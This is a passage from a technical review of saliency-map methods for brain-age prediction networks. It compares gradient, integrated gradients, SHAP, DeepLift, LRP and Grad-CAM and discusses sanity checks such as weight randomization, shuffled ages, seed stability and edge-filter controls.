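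This depends on how the scan is scaled. Siegel, Cole and colleagues subtract 232.55 from the brightness values and divide by 414.41, both constants from their training set. If the background is scaled the same way, its value becomes −0.56, and input times gradient can give it nonzero scores again. The voxels that now score zero are those with an original brightness of about 233. Siegel, Cole and colleagues object to the method because zero stands for tissue outside the brain or an artefact, which is a good objection for unscaled scans. After scaling, the zero reference is a uniform grey block, which is no better as a comparison but fails in different places.

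### Integrated gradients and gradient SHAP

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over a path. It starts from a baseline b, moves to the scan in a straight line, and computes the gradient at points along the way:

score = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + t(x − b), for t from 0 to 1

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method has the conservation property. In the ventricle example with a baseline of 30 ml, the gradient is 0.5 along the first third of the path and zero after that. The average gradient is one sixth, and multiplying it by the 30 ml difference gives the correct 5 years.

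A computer can only approximate the average gradient, using a finite number of points along the path. Guo and colleagues used 50 points and a baseline of zero. On their test set, integrated gradients took about four and a half minutes on a graphics processor and more than 50 minutes on ordinary processors. Most other methods took roughly ten seconds on the graphics processor. If the sum of the scores differs from f(x) − f(b) by more than a fraction of a year, the path needs more points.

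With a zero baseline, the points on the path are dimmer copies of the same brain. A network trained on scans of standard brightness has never processed a brain at a tenth of that brightness, so its gradients there may be erratic, but they count as much as the others in the average. The black background again gets a score of zero.

A default baseline can easily go unexamined. For example, He, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-to-monkey transfer learning identifies the frontal white matter as a key determinant*, gave brain-age networks two images per brain, the registered scan and a map of how much each spot had shrunk or expanded relative to a template. They computed saliency maps using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. In the second image, 1 means the same volume as the template and values below 1 mean shrinkage, so a baseline of zero represents a brain whose tissue has vanished.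 A baseline of 1 would have compared each brain with the template, which is closer to what a reader would assume.

Gradient SHAP, also called expected gradients in a closely related form, replaces the fixed baseline with scans of other people. It repeatedly draws a random scan b and a random point on the line from b to x, which usually carries some added noise, and averages

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ at the random point

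Over many draws, the scores add up to the difference between this person's predicted age and the average prediction for the reference scans. That average prediction is a sensible reference and, unlike the average brain, involves no blurring.

The weak point is the number of draws. Guo and colleagues used five, whereas Geiger and colleagues used 50 training images in their comparison of baselines. In the ventricle example, suppose the ventricles measure 30 ml in every reference brain. Each draw has a one in three chance of landing where the gradient is not zero. With five draws, there is a 13% chance that all of them miss and the map gives the ventricles a score of zero. Averaging over hundreds of people hides this error, so a smooth group map is not evidence that the individual maps are reliable.

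### DeepLift

DeepLift also compares the scan with a baseline, but it doesn't follow a path between them. It runs both through the network, records the difference in each neuron's value, and passes these differences back layer by layer. In a linear layer, an input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline, wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). At a ReLU, the simplest rule, called rescale, multiplies by the change in output divided by the change in input. In the ventricle example this gives 5 years directly, because DeepLift compares the end points and ignores the slope at 60 ml.

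The choice of rule matters when a neuron receives both positive and negative inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +10 from one feature and −8 from another, and both inputs are zero for the baseline. The inputs sum to 2, so the output is 2. The rescale rule assigns the features +10 and −8. An alternative called reveal-cancel averages over the order in which the features are added. If the positive feature is added first, the output rises to 10 and then falls by 8. If the negative feature is added first, the output stays at zero, then rises by 2 when the positive feature is added. The averages are +6 and −4. Under both rules the contributions sum to 2, and neither rule is wrong, but the two would produce maps of different strength.

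Taylor, Shock and colleagues (2022), in *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages*, used reveal-cancel on a brain-age network because it gave more consistent maps. They compared a baseline of zeros with a composite of all their test scans and found almost identical results, whereas the baseline had a large effect in the climate example of Mamalakis and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that Taylor and colleagues compared only the share of each brain region that fell in the top 1% of scores, which can stay the same while signs and magnitudes change. Their network was also fairly inaccurate, with an average error of 6.55 years over an age range of 18 to 89.

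Siegel, Cole and colleagues used the mean of 10,000 training scans as the baseline. They call such a choice ad hoc and would prefer to use a large set of individual scans, but found that this required too much computation for 3D images.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, until it reaches the voxels. The share is the neuron's relevance, R. Let zᵢⱼ be the input that neuron j receives from neuron i, meaning the value of i times the weight of the connection, and let Zⱼ be the sum of all inputs to j. The zero rule divides relevance in proportion to the inputs:

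Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Zⱼ) Rⱼ

The epsilon rule adds a small constant to keep the program from dividing by a number close to zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / (Zⱼ + ε)) Rⱼ

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative inputs separately, with α − β = 1:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺ / Zⱼ⁺ − β zᵢⱼ⁻ / Zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ

Here the plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative inputs and their sums. The z-plus rule is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative inputs.

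The neuron from the DeepLift example shows how far the rules diverge. It receives +10 and −8, and its relevance is 2.

| Rule | Share of the +10 input | Share of the −8 input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +10 | −8 | 2 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 0.5 | +8 | −6.4 | 1.6 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| Z-plus | +2 | 0 | 2 |

The 2022 review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* is one of several works to note that LRP with the zero rule reproduces input times gradient in networks whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs or similar. It therefore has the same noise and cannot assign relevance to black voxels. The epsilon rule loses some of the relevance, 0.4 in the table, and over many layers the scores may add up to much less than the output they are supposed to divide.

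The alpha-beta and z-plus rules preserve the total relevance but change how it is divided between positive and negative inputs. The negative input in the example is 80% as strong as the positive one. With α = 2 and β = 1, it gets half as much relevance as the positive one, and it would still get half if it were only 5% as strong. With z-plus it gets nothing. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) uses a rule of this kind in Alzheimer's classification because it lets the researcher adjust the weight of evidence for the disease relative to evidence against it. That can be reasonable for a classifier, since the question is often which evidence supports the diagnosis.

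In regression, a well-preserved cortex that lowers the predicted age by four years matters as much as large ventricles that raise it by four. A rule that discounts either contribution no longer describes how the network reached its prediction. Siegel, Cole and colleagues list this unequal weighting as one of three plausible reasons for LRP's poor results on brain scans. The other two are a bias towards high-contrast borders and the amplification of extreme brightness values. They have not yet tested the three separately.

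In practice, software combines several rules. Siegel, Cole and colleagues used the epsilon rule for the final layer and either z-plus or alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) for the convolutional layers. Two of their four variants used a flat rule at the first layer, which spreads relevance evenly over all the voxels that a filter covers. Taylor and colleagues tried α = 1, 2 and 3 and found that higher values gave more contrast and less smooth clusters. At the input they used a rule that accounts for the lowest and highest possible brightness. These combinations can still produce negative scores because the final layer follows the epsilon rule. A neuron that feeds into the final layer and lowers the predicted age gets negative relevance, which z-plus then passes to the inputs that activated the neuron. In the layers below, z-plus still ignores the suppression of one feature by another.

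Taylor and colleagues' LRP maps marked the ventricles, while their DeepLift maps favoured the tissue next to them. Multiplying by the low intensity of dark voxels does not explain the difference, because the DeepLift maps showed the same pattern without that step. Taylor and colleagues speculate that both methods reflect the same process, in which the ventricles widen as the surrounding tissue shrinks. A bias of LRP's alpha-beta rule towards high-contrast borders could explain the difference equally well, and the maps alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

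Two further details affect LRP more than other methods. The first is the normalisation layers in networks such as ResNet, which the software usually merges with the neighbouring convolutions before computing the map. The merged network makes the same predictions, but LRP can give it a different map. The second is the scaling of the target, because LRP divides up the output itself. Siegel, Cole and colleagues trained their networks on ages measured in standard deviations from the mean, so an output of zero means average age. This resembles the retraining remedy of Letzgus and colleagues, with the average age as the reference. If every layer follows the z-plus rule, all scores take the sign of the output. The map of anyone with a below-average predicted age is therefore negative throughout, and would appear blank in a figure that displays only positive scores.

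### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer, normally the last one, and never returns to the voxels. Each filter k in that layer produces a coarse 3D image Aₖ. Grad-CAM weights each image by its average gradient, adds them up and removes negative values:

wₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ)

The program then enlarges the result to the size of the scan. A standard ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, which reduces a block of 160 × 192 × 160 voxels of 1 mm to 5 × 6 × 5 cells, each about 3 cm wide. The interpolated map looks smooth but is too coarse to separate the hippocampus from the ventricle beside it.

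Grad-CAM's map is coarse, and it may also assign scores to the wrong tissue. If the network simply averages each Aₖ and applies a linear layer, the weighted sum before the ReLU divides the prediction exactly among the cells, apart from a constant. But placing a cell's score on the tissue beneath it is doubtful, because after dozens of convolutions the cell's value can depend on tissue far outside its own 3 cm. Siegel, Cole and colleagues add that Grad-CAM assumes a hierarchy in which edges form shapes and shapes form objects, with the objects represented in the last layer. A white-matter lesion may not fit this assumption, because it is just a group of unusually bright voxels that an early layer could detect.

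The final ReLU removes every cell that lowers the predicted age. Leaving it out is easy and makes more sense for regression. An earlier layer gives a finer grid (about 10 × 12 × 10 cells one stage earlier), but Siegel, Cole and colleagues found that maps from the earliest stages were diffuse and nearly always worse.

The LayerCAM variant weights each position by its own gradient and merges the maps from several layers. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) adapts it to a network that predicts age from the hippocampus's functional connections. Values in the shallow layers are smaller, so the study scales those maps up before merging them. The amount of scaling determines how much fine detail appears in the merged map, so it is another setting to report.

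### From raw scores to a figure

Published maps rarely show raw scores. Siegel, Cole and colleagues processed theirs in four steps:

1. Take absolute values.
2. Smooth with a Gaussian filter of 4 mm full width at half maximum, which means that a voxel's influence falls to half at a distance of 2 mm.
3. Divide by the map's 99th percentile, so that maps from different people and methods have similar ranges.
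4. Remove everything below the 99th percentile.

The order of the first two steps affects the map. At the border of a ventricle, neighbouring voxels often have gradients of opposite sign because the network responds to the contrast between them. Smoothing the signed scores first makes them cancel, so the border fades. Taking absolute values first preserves it. Neither order is wrong, but two studies that both report "absolute values and 4 mm smoothing" can produce different maps if they apply the steps in different orders.

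The width of the smoothing filter sets the finest detail a reader can trust. To compare patients with multiple sclerosis to controls, Siegel, Cole and colleagues used an 8 mm filter and kept only positive scores. Cortex is 2 to 4 mm thick, so a filter that wide blends its scores with those of the white matter below and the fluid above.

Dividing by a percentile removes the unit, so the scores no longer add up to a number of years, and a person whose brain-age gap is 10 years can have the same map as one whose gap is 1 year. Guo and colleagues also rescaled the absolute values of each map but did no other post-processing, reasoning that uneven treatment can bias a comparison of methods.

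A percentile cut-off always leaves the same number of voxels, even if the network has learned nothing. One per cent of a block of 4.9 million voxels is about 49,000, or 49 ml, which is enough to cover the lateral ventricles of many older adults. Counting only the roughly 1.5 million voxels inside the brain leaves 15 ml. Few studies report which voxels they counted. The cut-off also varies between studies. Taylor and colleagues kept the top 1% of positive scores, while *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* kept the top 20%.

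Siegel, Cole and colleagues tried cut-offs at the 0th, 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles and chose the 99th because it gave the best scores in nearly all their tests. Picking the best cut-off separately for each task and method barely changed the ranking of the methods. These results support using the 99th percentile to compare methods on targets of limited size. They don't show that a network uses only 1% of the scan to predict age, because a figure with this cut-off would look just as focused if the evidence were spread over the whole cortex.

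### Transformer networks

A transformer cuts the scan into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information across patches using attention. It can combine information from distant parts of the brain in its early layers, which a convolutional network cannot. Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 with two transformers trained on the same scans. The simple vision transformer connects all patches, while the Swin transformer mainly connects neighbouring patches and merges them in stages, much as a convolutional network does.

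The average error was 2.66 years for the ResNet, 2.67 for the Swin transformer and 3.02 for the simple transformer. Predictions from the ResNet and the Swin transformer correlated at 0.94, and those from two ResNets with different seeds correlated at 0.96, so switching to the Swin transformer changed the predictions only slightly more than changing the seed did. Patients in six diagnostic groups, including multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's disease, had larger brain-age gaps, and the increase was similar in all three networks.

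The team also computed input times gradient for each network and averaged the maps over healthy people and training runs. The maps for all three networks highlighted the cerebellum, the basal ganglia and the brain stem. The researchers attribute the small remaining differences to how the method interacts with each type of network, and they treat the maps as supplementary because they doubt how reliable such methods are. The maps also look alike partly because each one is a gradient multiplied by the same scans. Comparing the gradients before multiplication would be a stricter test. The agreement between the predictions is better evidence that the networks work alike, though networks that rely on different regions can also agree if those regions age together.

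The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, integrated gradients and gradient SHAP need only the gradient, so they work on transformers unchanged. Their maps may show a faint grid, because the network's first layer applies the same weights to every patch. Grad-CAM needs a spatial layer, so the researcher has to arrange the patches back into a 3D grid, and the patch size then limits the resolution. Guided backpropagation has little effect, because it changes the gradient only at ReLUs and most transformers use smoother functions. LRP and DeepLift need additional rules for attention, which multiplies values computed from the scan by one another instead of by fixed weights. Siegel, Cole and colleagues repeated their tests of the methods on a second convolutional network but not on a transformer, so applying their recommendation of SmoothGrad to transformers is an extrapolation.

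### The methods side by side

| Method | What it measures | Main setting | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Sensitivity | Sign kept or dropped; brain mask | Noise; scores outside the brain; no score where an effect has levelled off |
| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity, averaged over noisy copies | Noise level (0.1) and number of copies (20) | Doesn't explain why two people's predictions differ |
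| Guided backpropagation | Sensitivity along pathways that raise the prediction | None; requires ReLUs | Loses evidence for a younger age; scores outside the brain |
| Input times gradient | Approximate contribution against an all-zero scan | Intensity scaling | No score wherever the scaled scan is zero |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution against a chosen baseline | Baseline; number of points (50) | Unrealistic scans along the path; no score where scan and baseline are equal |
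| Gradient SHAP | Average contribution against other people's scans | Reference scans; number of draws (5 to 50) | Unstable individual maps with few draws |
| DeepLift | Contribution against a chosen baseline, by layer-wise rules | Baseline; rule for nonlinear layers | Result depends on an ad hoc baseline |
| LRP, zero or epsilon rule | Roughly the same as input times gradient | Size of ε | Noise; with epsilon, scores that don't add up |
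| LRP, alpha-beta or z-plus rule | Share of the output, with negative inputs discounted | α and β; choice of rule for each layer | Weakens or loses evidence for a younger age; may favour high-contrast borders |
| Grad-CAM | Positive contribution of coarse cells in one layer | Network layer | Cells about 3 cm wide; loses evidence for a younger age |

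## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

Saliency methods compute their scores from the scan as well as the network, so a map can show recognisable anatomy even if the network has learned nothing. To check whether training affects the map, researchers can randomise the network's weights, retrain it on shuffled ages, retrain it with a new seed, switch to another architecture, or compare the map with the output of a simple edge filter. The first and last checks take minutes, while the other three require at least one more training run. A map must depend on training to show what the network learned, but that dependence doesn't guarantee that the map is correct.

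### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the tests with random weights and shuffled labels in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. They randomised their largest network, Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, in 17 steps. After the last step, nothing the network had learned remained, so a map that depended on its training should have changed beyond recognition.

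They measured the change with a rank correlation, which is high when two maps rank the pixels in a similar order of importance. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as the weights did, while maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the maps kept the signs of their values. With signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomization.

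Published brain-age maps often drop the signs, the part of these two methods' maps that depended most clearly on the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the mixed result to multiplying by the input. Even if two networks have unrelated gradients, multiplying those gradients by the same image gives two maps with the same dark and bright areas. The effect is strongest in images with a large empty background, such as skull-stripped scans. The brain fills only about 30% of a typical block, so if the background is zero, about 70% of the scores are zero in both maps. This makes a correlation over the whole block misleadingly high, so it is better to compute it only inside the brain.

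The random network also needs new values in its normalisation layers, because the old ones retain some of what the network learned about typical brightness. Adebayo and colleagues reset these values along with the weights.

*Signal or noise?* (2026) applied 12 attribution methods to networks that recognise nine diagnoses from electrocardiograms. Randomising the networks' weights quickly reduced the correlation between the new maps and the originals, but for some methods it never reached zero.

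This test is easy to pass, since even a map of random noise would pass if the noise changed with the weights. The plain gradient passed on photographs, but in Guo and colleagues' brain-age network it assigned broad, diffuse scores outside the brain.

### Why an untrained network can produce an anatomical map

Adebayo and colleagues show with a one-layer network why random weights can still trace the edges in an image. A version in one dimension is easy to follow. Take a row of voxels that crosses from white matter into a ventricle:

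10, 10, 10, 2, 2, 2

At each position, a filter subtracts the next voxel from the previous one. A ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, and the network adds everything up. The filter gives zero wherever brightness is constant and 8 at the two positions next to the border. If the row continues at the same brightness on both sides, the output is 16, and its gradient is

0, +1, +1, −1, −1, 0

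The gradient marks the wall of the ventricle, although the filter is untrained and has no connection with age. A filter with the opposite signs would mark borders that run from dark to bright. More generally, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, a pattern that is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they proved it only for one layer.

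However, a map with strong scores along the ventricles isn't necessarily a failure. When a ventricle enlarges, the voxels at its wall change, so a network that measures ventricle size should be sensitive there. The trained and untrained networks' maps may then both highlight the ventricles. Training contributed the difference between the two maps, which readers can't see in a figure that includes only the trained network's map.

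### Retraining on shuffled ages

In the second test, the researcher shuffles the ages among the people in the training set and trains a new network. The network can still memorise which age goes with which scan, but it can't learn how brains age. If its maps resemble the original network's, both sets reflect something other than the relationship between anatomy and age.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched those labels on more than 95% of the training pictures, while accuracy on new pictures stayed at chance. Maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Integrated gradients and input times gradient did too, though many values in their maps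 changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Training a network on shuffled ages can reveal a failure that randomizing the weights misses. The network trained on shuffled ages still has orderly filters and may respond to folds, ventricles and tissue borders much as one trained on the correct ages does. A saliency method could therefore give a different map for random weights but nearly the same map for shuffled ages.

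*Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls the random-label test extremely time-consuming, because a network needs long training with specially adjusted settings to memorise random labels. A smaller training set makes the test feasible, as long as the comparison network is trained on the same scans with their true ages.

In regression, a network that fails to memorise the shuffled ages can minimise its squared error by predicting the average age for everyone. Its gradients are then close to zero, and its map contains only small fluctuations. Dividing by the 99th percentile enlarges these until the map looks as strong as any other. The map will probably differ from the original, so the method will appear to pass. The training error and the size of the raw gradients show whether this has happened.

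A useful variant shuffles ages only among people scanned at the same site. This breaks the link between brain and age within each site but keeps any difference in average age between sites. If a network trained on these shuffled ages still predicts age better than chance in new people from those sites, it is probably relying on differences between scanners. Its map then shows how the chosen method displays that shortcut.

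### Retraining with new seeds

Two networks trained on the same scans with different random seeds usually have similar accuracy but different weights. If their maps agree, the result at least doesn't depend on a single training run. Munroe and colleagues found that 62 of 75 studies in their review of brain imaging did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations, and they list only two that varied the starting weights.

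Studies often find only modest agreement between saliency maps from separately trained networks. In *Signal or noise?*, maps from different starting weights had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods, although every network was highly accurate. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, trained ten networks to separate 166 people with Alzheimer's disease from 512 healthy people and compared six methods. None reached an intraclass correlation above 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But the networks were right only 75% of the time, the same accuracy as calling everyone healthy in a sample with those proportions. Poorly trained networks may have contributed as much to the disagreement as the saliency methods did.

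Shi and colleagues also point out that maps from different networks can disagree even when the saliency method is sound. One network may rely on the ventricles and another on the cortex, so two very different maps can both be faithful. They tried to allow for this by ranking the scores within each map and comparing scores of equal rank, regardless of their location in the brain. This removes the penalty for using different regions, but the comparison then doesn't measure whether two maps highlight the same anatomy.

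Methods with a random component, such as SmoothGrad and gradient SHAP, can produce different maps for the same network, so it helps to compute the map twice. If the two maps differ as much as maps from networks trained with different seeds, the method needs more noisy copies (for SmoothGrad) or more reference scans (for gradient SHAP). If the two maps agree, the differences between seeds must come from the networks or from how the method responds to their weights.

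High agreement between maps from repeated training runs is also hard to interpret. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a comparison of four methods across repeated training runs for Alzheimer's classification. The distance between average maps was about ten times smaller for input times gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP than for occlusion, which covers up parts of the scan. LRP did best overall, and the review treats this as a sign that LRP is superior. The good result for guided backpropagation is a reason for caution, because a method whose maps barely change when the weights are random will also barely change with a new training seed.

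### One hundred seeds for brain age

In *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, Cho and Wallraven (2022) ran the largest test of this kind on brain age. They used 1,452 scans from four public datasets and set aside 146 for testing. They trained a 3D ResNet-50 under four conditions, with or without nonlinear registration and with or without augmentation (randomly mirroring, tilting or warping the training scans), using the same 100 seeds in each. Each seed also changed how the remaining scans were split between training and validation.

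The researchers computed maps by guided backpropagation, averaged them over the test scans, and counted the voxels that ranked among the most important in more than half of the networks. The count was highest for networks trained on registered, augmented scans. Registration increased it more than augmentation did.

The highest-scoring regions also differed. With registered scans, they were mostly the third and lateral ventricles, other fluid spaces and the parahippocampal region. With unregistered scans, they were mostly in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain. The brainstem ranked high in both. The better networks in the two groups had errors of about 5.4 and 6.1 years, so their accuracy differed by less than a year even though their highest-scoring regions were mostly different.

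Cho and Wallraven conclude that researchers shouldn't interpret brain-age markers from a single model, which seems right. Their view that the maps from registered, augmented scans are the most robust is less certain, because guided backpropagation failed both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Registration puts everyone's ventricles in the same place, so maps that mostly reproduce the scan would agree more after registration, whatever the networks had learned.

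Networks in the registered, augmented condition agreed most throughout training, and the first networks compared had an average error of about 30 years. Guessing the average age for everyone would have given an average error of less than 20 years. Agreement between networks this inaccurate is unlikely to come from their having learned the same signs of ageing.

Two choices in the analysis make the regional results harder to interpret. Cho and Wallraven computed gradients of the absolute error rather than of the predicted age, and they used guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients. The gradient of the error has the same sign as the gradient of the predicted age when the network overestimates a person's age, and the opposite sign when it underestimates it. The average map therefore mixes pathways that raise the prediction, from people whose age was overestimated, with pathways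 that lower it, from people whose age was underestimated.

Cho and Wallraven also assigned voxels to regions with a standard atlas, but they describe no step that aligns the maps of unregistered scans with it, so a voxel labelled "occipital lobe" may lie in different tissue in different people.

An untrained ResNet-50 would have been an easy control to run. If its guided backpropagation maps also emphasised the ventricles in registered scans and the back of the head in unregistered ones, the contrast would come from the images and the method. If they didn't, there would be much stronger evidence that registration changes what networks learn.

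### Changing the architecture or the training data

A new seed doesn't change the network's design, so any artefact of that design will recur. Changing the architecture is a more demanding test. If a convolutional network and a transformer of similar accuracy give the same map, the pattern probably doesn't come from one network's layers. It could still come from the scan, as with the input-times-gradient maps that Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues found were similar across three architectures.

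Disagreement between saliency maps from different architectures is hard to interpret because the same saliency method can behave differently on each. With Grad-CAM, smoothing both maps to the coarser resolution removes the difference in resolution as a cause. Comparing the networks' predictions also helps, because if two networks make nearly identical errors for the same people but have very different maps, the saliency method is the first thing to suspect.

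Changing the training data tests whether a map depends on one group of people or scanners. Munroe and colleagues found three studies that compared average maps across datasets, and all three reported that the maps were stable. In one study, maps from a network trained on ADNI and a network trained on an in-house dataset had a correlation of 0.59. This is clearly above chance, but it means that one map accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the other.

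How scans are prepared can affect saliency maps as much as who was scanned. Dartora and colleagues made SmoothGrad maps for four brain-age networks and found similar patterns in the three trained on whole heads. The maps for the fourth network, trained on skull-stripped scans, varied more.

Researchers also have to test the stability of the result they want to report. An average map can be stable across networks even when a small difference between two groups, such as men and women, is not.

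### Comparing the map with an edge filter

An edge filter uses only the scan. A common choice is the Laplace filter, which in three dimensions gives each voxel the score

sum of its six neighbours − 6 × its own brightness

The score is zero in uniform tissue and large where brightness changes abruptly. The filter has no trainable weights and no information about age. If its output matches the saliency map, the map alone is not evidence that the network learned anything.

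*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) includes this control. It scores saliency maps by how well they find lesions in MRI slices, and it scores the Laplace and Sobel edge filters and an untrained network the same way. A saliency method's success can be evidence about the trained model only if the method beats all three.

In brain-age models, a high correlation between the saliency map and an edge filter suggests that the map may not depend on training, but doesn't prove it, because real ageing changes also show up at borders. It is more informative to predict each voxel's saliency from the edge filter and the scan's brightness, subtract that prediction and examine the remainder. If the remainder is similar across seeds and disappears when the weights are random, it probably reflects training. This method can underestimate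 what the network learned, because it also removes any real signal that follows the edges.

### The watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that conspicuous parts of an image can dominate a map. Their watermark experiment used three training sets. The watermark was a useful clue in only one of them, where it appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They then computed maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

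The networks trained with this clue did use it. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on pictures similar to the training set, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. A good map should differ between these networks and those for which the watermark carried no information.

None of the five methods did so to any useful extent. Whenever the watermark was visible, its pixels received about twice the average importance. The table shows how much of the variation in this relative importance each factor explained.

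| Method | Watermark visible in the test picture | Watermark informative or uninformative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 3% |
| Laplace filter | 39% | 0% |
| Brightness of the picture itself | 51% | 0% |

The last column somewhat understates the effect of training, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the watermark's visibility already accounts for most of the variation. Training made more difference in another comparison, where the maps assigned the watermark more importance for networks that had never encountered it during training than for those that had. This difference in training explained between 3% and 33% of the variation. The maps therefore depended partly on training,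 but they didn't show whether the watermark had been a clue, which is what someone looking for shortcuts needs to know.

Part of the result comes from the baseline. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted brightness values, so that zero meant white instead of black. The networks were just as accurate, but gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the bright watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three training sets. With a zero baseline, these methods multiply by the pixel's value or something close to it, and inversion gives bright pixels small values. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

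The experiment applies only partly to MRI. Clark and colleagues used small photographs, a network with three convolutional layers and a classification task. They didn't test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, which did best in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Regression changes the network's output but not the backward pass through the layers, so there is little reason to expect it to protect a map from this problem. It is still unclear whether the effect is as large in a deep 3D network. The tests by Siegel, Cole and colleagues on brain measurements of known location address this question more directly.

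The problem is also harder to notice in brain scans because the ventricles are both conspicuous and informative, two properties that the experiment could separate. Clark and colleagues make the same point about brain lesions, which often stand out from the tissue around them.

### Is a stable map a good map?

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) gives a much more favourable assessment of stability. It compares seven metrics for judging saliency maps, using eight attribution methods on structural scans from UK Biobank and ADNI, with two prediction tasks and several architectures. The "robustness" metric measures how stable a map is when training starts from different random weights.

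The study checks the metrics against voxel-based morphometry (a statistical comparison of local tissue volume across people), associations with brain-region volumes, and radiologists' judgement. Only robustness did consistently well. Many widely used metrics had a negligible correlation with this clinical evidence, and the metrics often reflected the network's architecture more than the quality of the explanation.

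This could plausibly happen because every network can learn the real effects of ageing from the data, while the noise in a map changes from run to run. Methods that capture more of the real effect would then be both more stable and closer to the clinical evidence.

But all three standards measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. A map that only traced edges would also be stable, and it might agree fairly well with morphometry, because many age-related changes appear along the ventricles and cortical folds.

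Stability across training seeds can be misleading. Suppose the variation in a map has three independent parts: one that comes from the scan and is the same for any network, one that comes from what all trained networks learn, and one that is specific to a single network. The correlation between maps from two networks trained with different seeds is then the share of the total variation that comes from the first two parts. If an untrained network's map has the same total variation and the same part from the scan, its correlation with a trained network's map is the share from the scan alone.

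| | From the scan | Learned by all trained networks | Specific to one network | Correlation between seeds | Correlation with an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Method B | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how two methods can be equally stable when only one reflects training. A correlation between seeds is therefore much more informative alongside a correlation with an untrained network. The same idea can be used to test the robustness metric, by scoring an edge filter alongside the eight attribution methods. The filter gives the same map for every seed, so it must get a perfect score.

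Stability is still useful for rejecting results. If a region appears in the maps of only two networks out of ten, a paper shouldn't present it as a general marker of ageing, even if both maps are faithful.

### Keeping reproducibility and faithfulness apart

*XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats reproducibility across seeds and faithfulness as separate requirements, because "a stable explanation may still describe a stable shortcut." The system it describes analyses brain-age models, checks the findings against the literature and retrains the model where the two conflict. Each finding has to pass one threshold for reproducibility and another for faithfulness before the system checks it against the literature.

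Their reproducibility score is the lowest of three numbers: the share of usable runs that support the finding, the share of runs in which the finding can be measured, and the numerical agreement between runs. If a finding can be measured in all five runs, four of them support it, and the agreement is 0.6, the score is 0.6. Taking the minimum prevents a good result on one number from hiding a poor one on another. The faithfulness check depends on the finding. To test a finding about the importance of an input feature, they change the feature and see whether the prediction moves in the expected direction.

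They tested this on 1,297 functional MRI scans from 613 people aged about 50 to 84. The input was a measure of how closely activity in 81 brain regions rises and falls together. The table below compares some of their models. "Confirmation" is the share of findings that reappeared in held-out data.

| Model | Average error (years) | Confirmation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 5.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
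| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 4.51 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Random forest (another ensemble of trees) | 4.73 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Graph transformer | 4.50 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Brain Network Transformer | 4.64 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The two measures disagreed most clearly for XGBoost. All its findings reappeared, but changing the features seldom had the expected effect. The graph transformer's findings mostly described its behaviour correctly but often failed to reappear.

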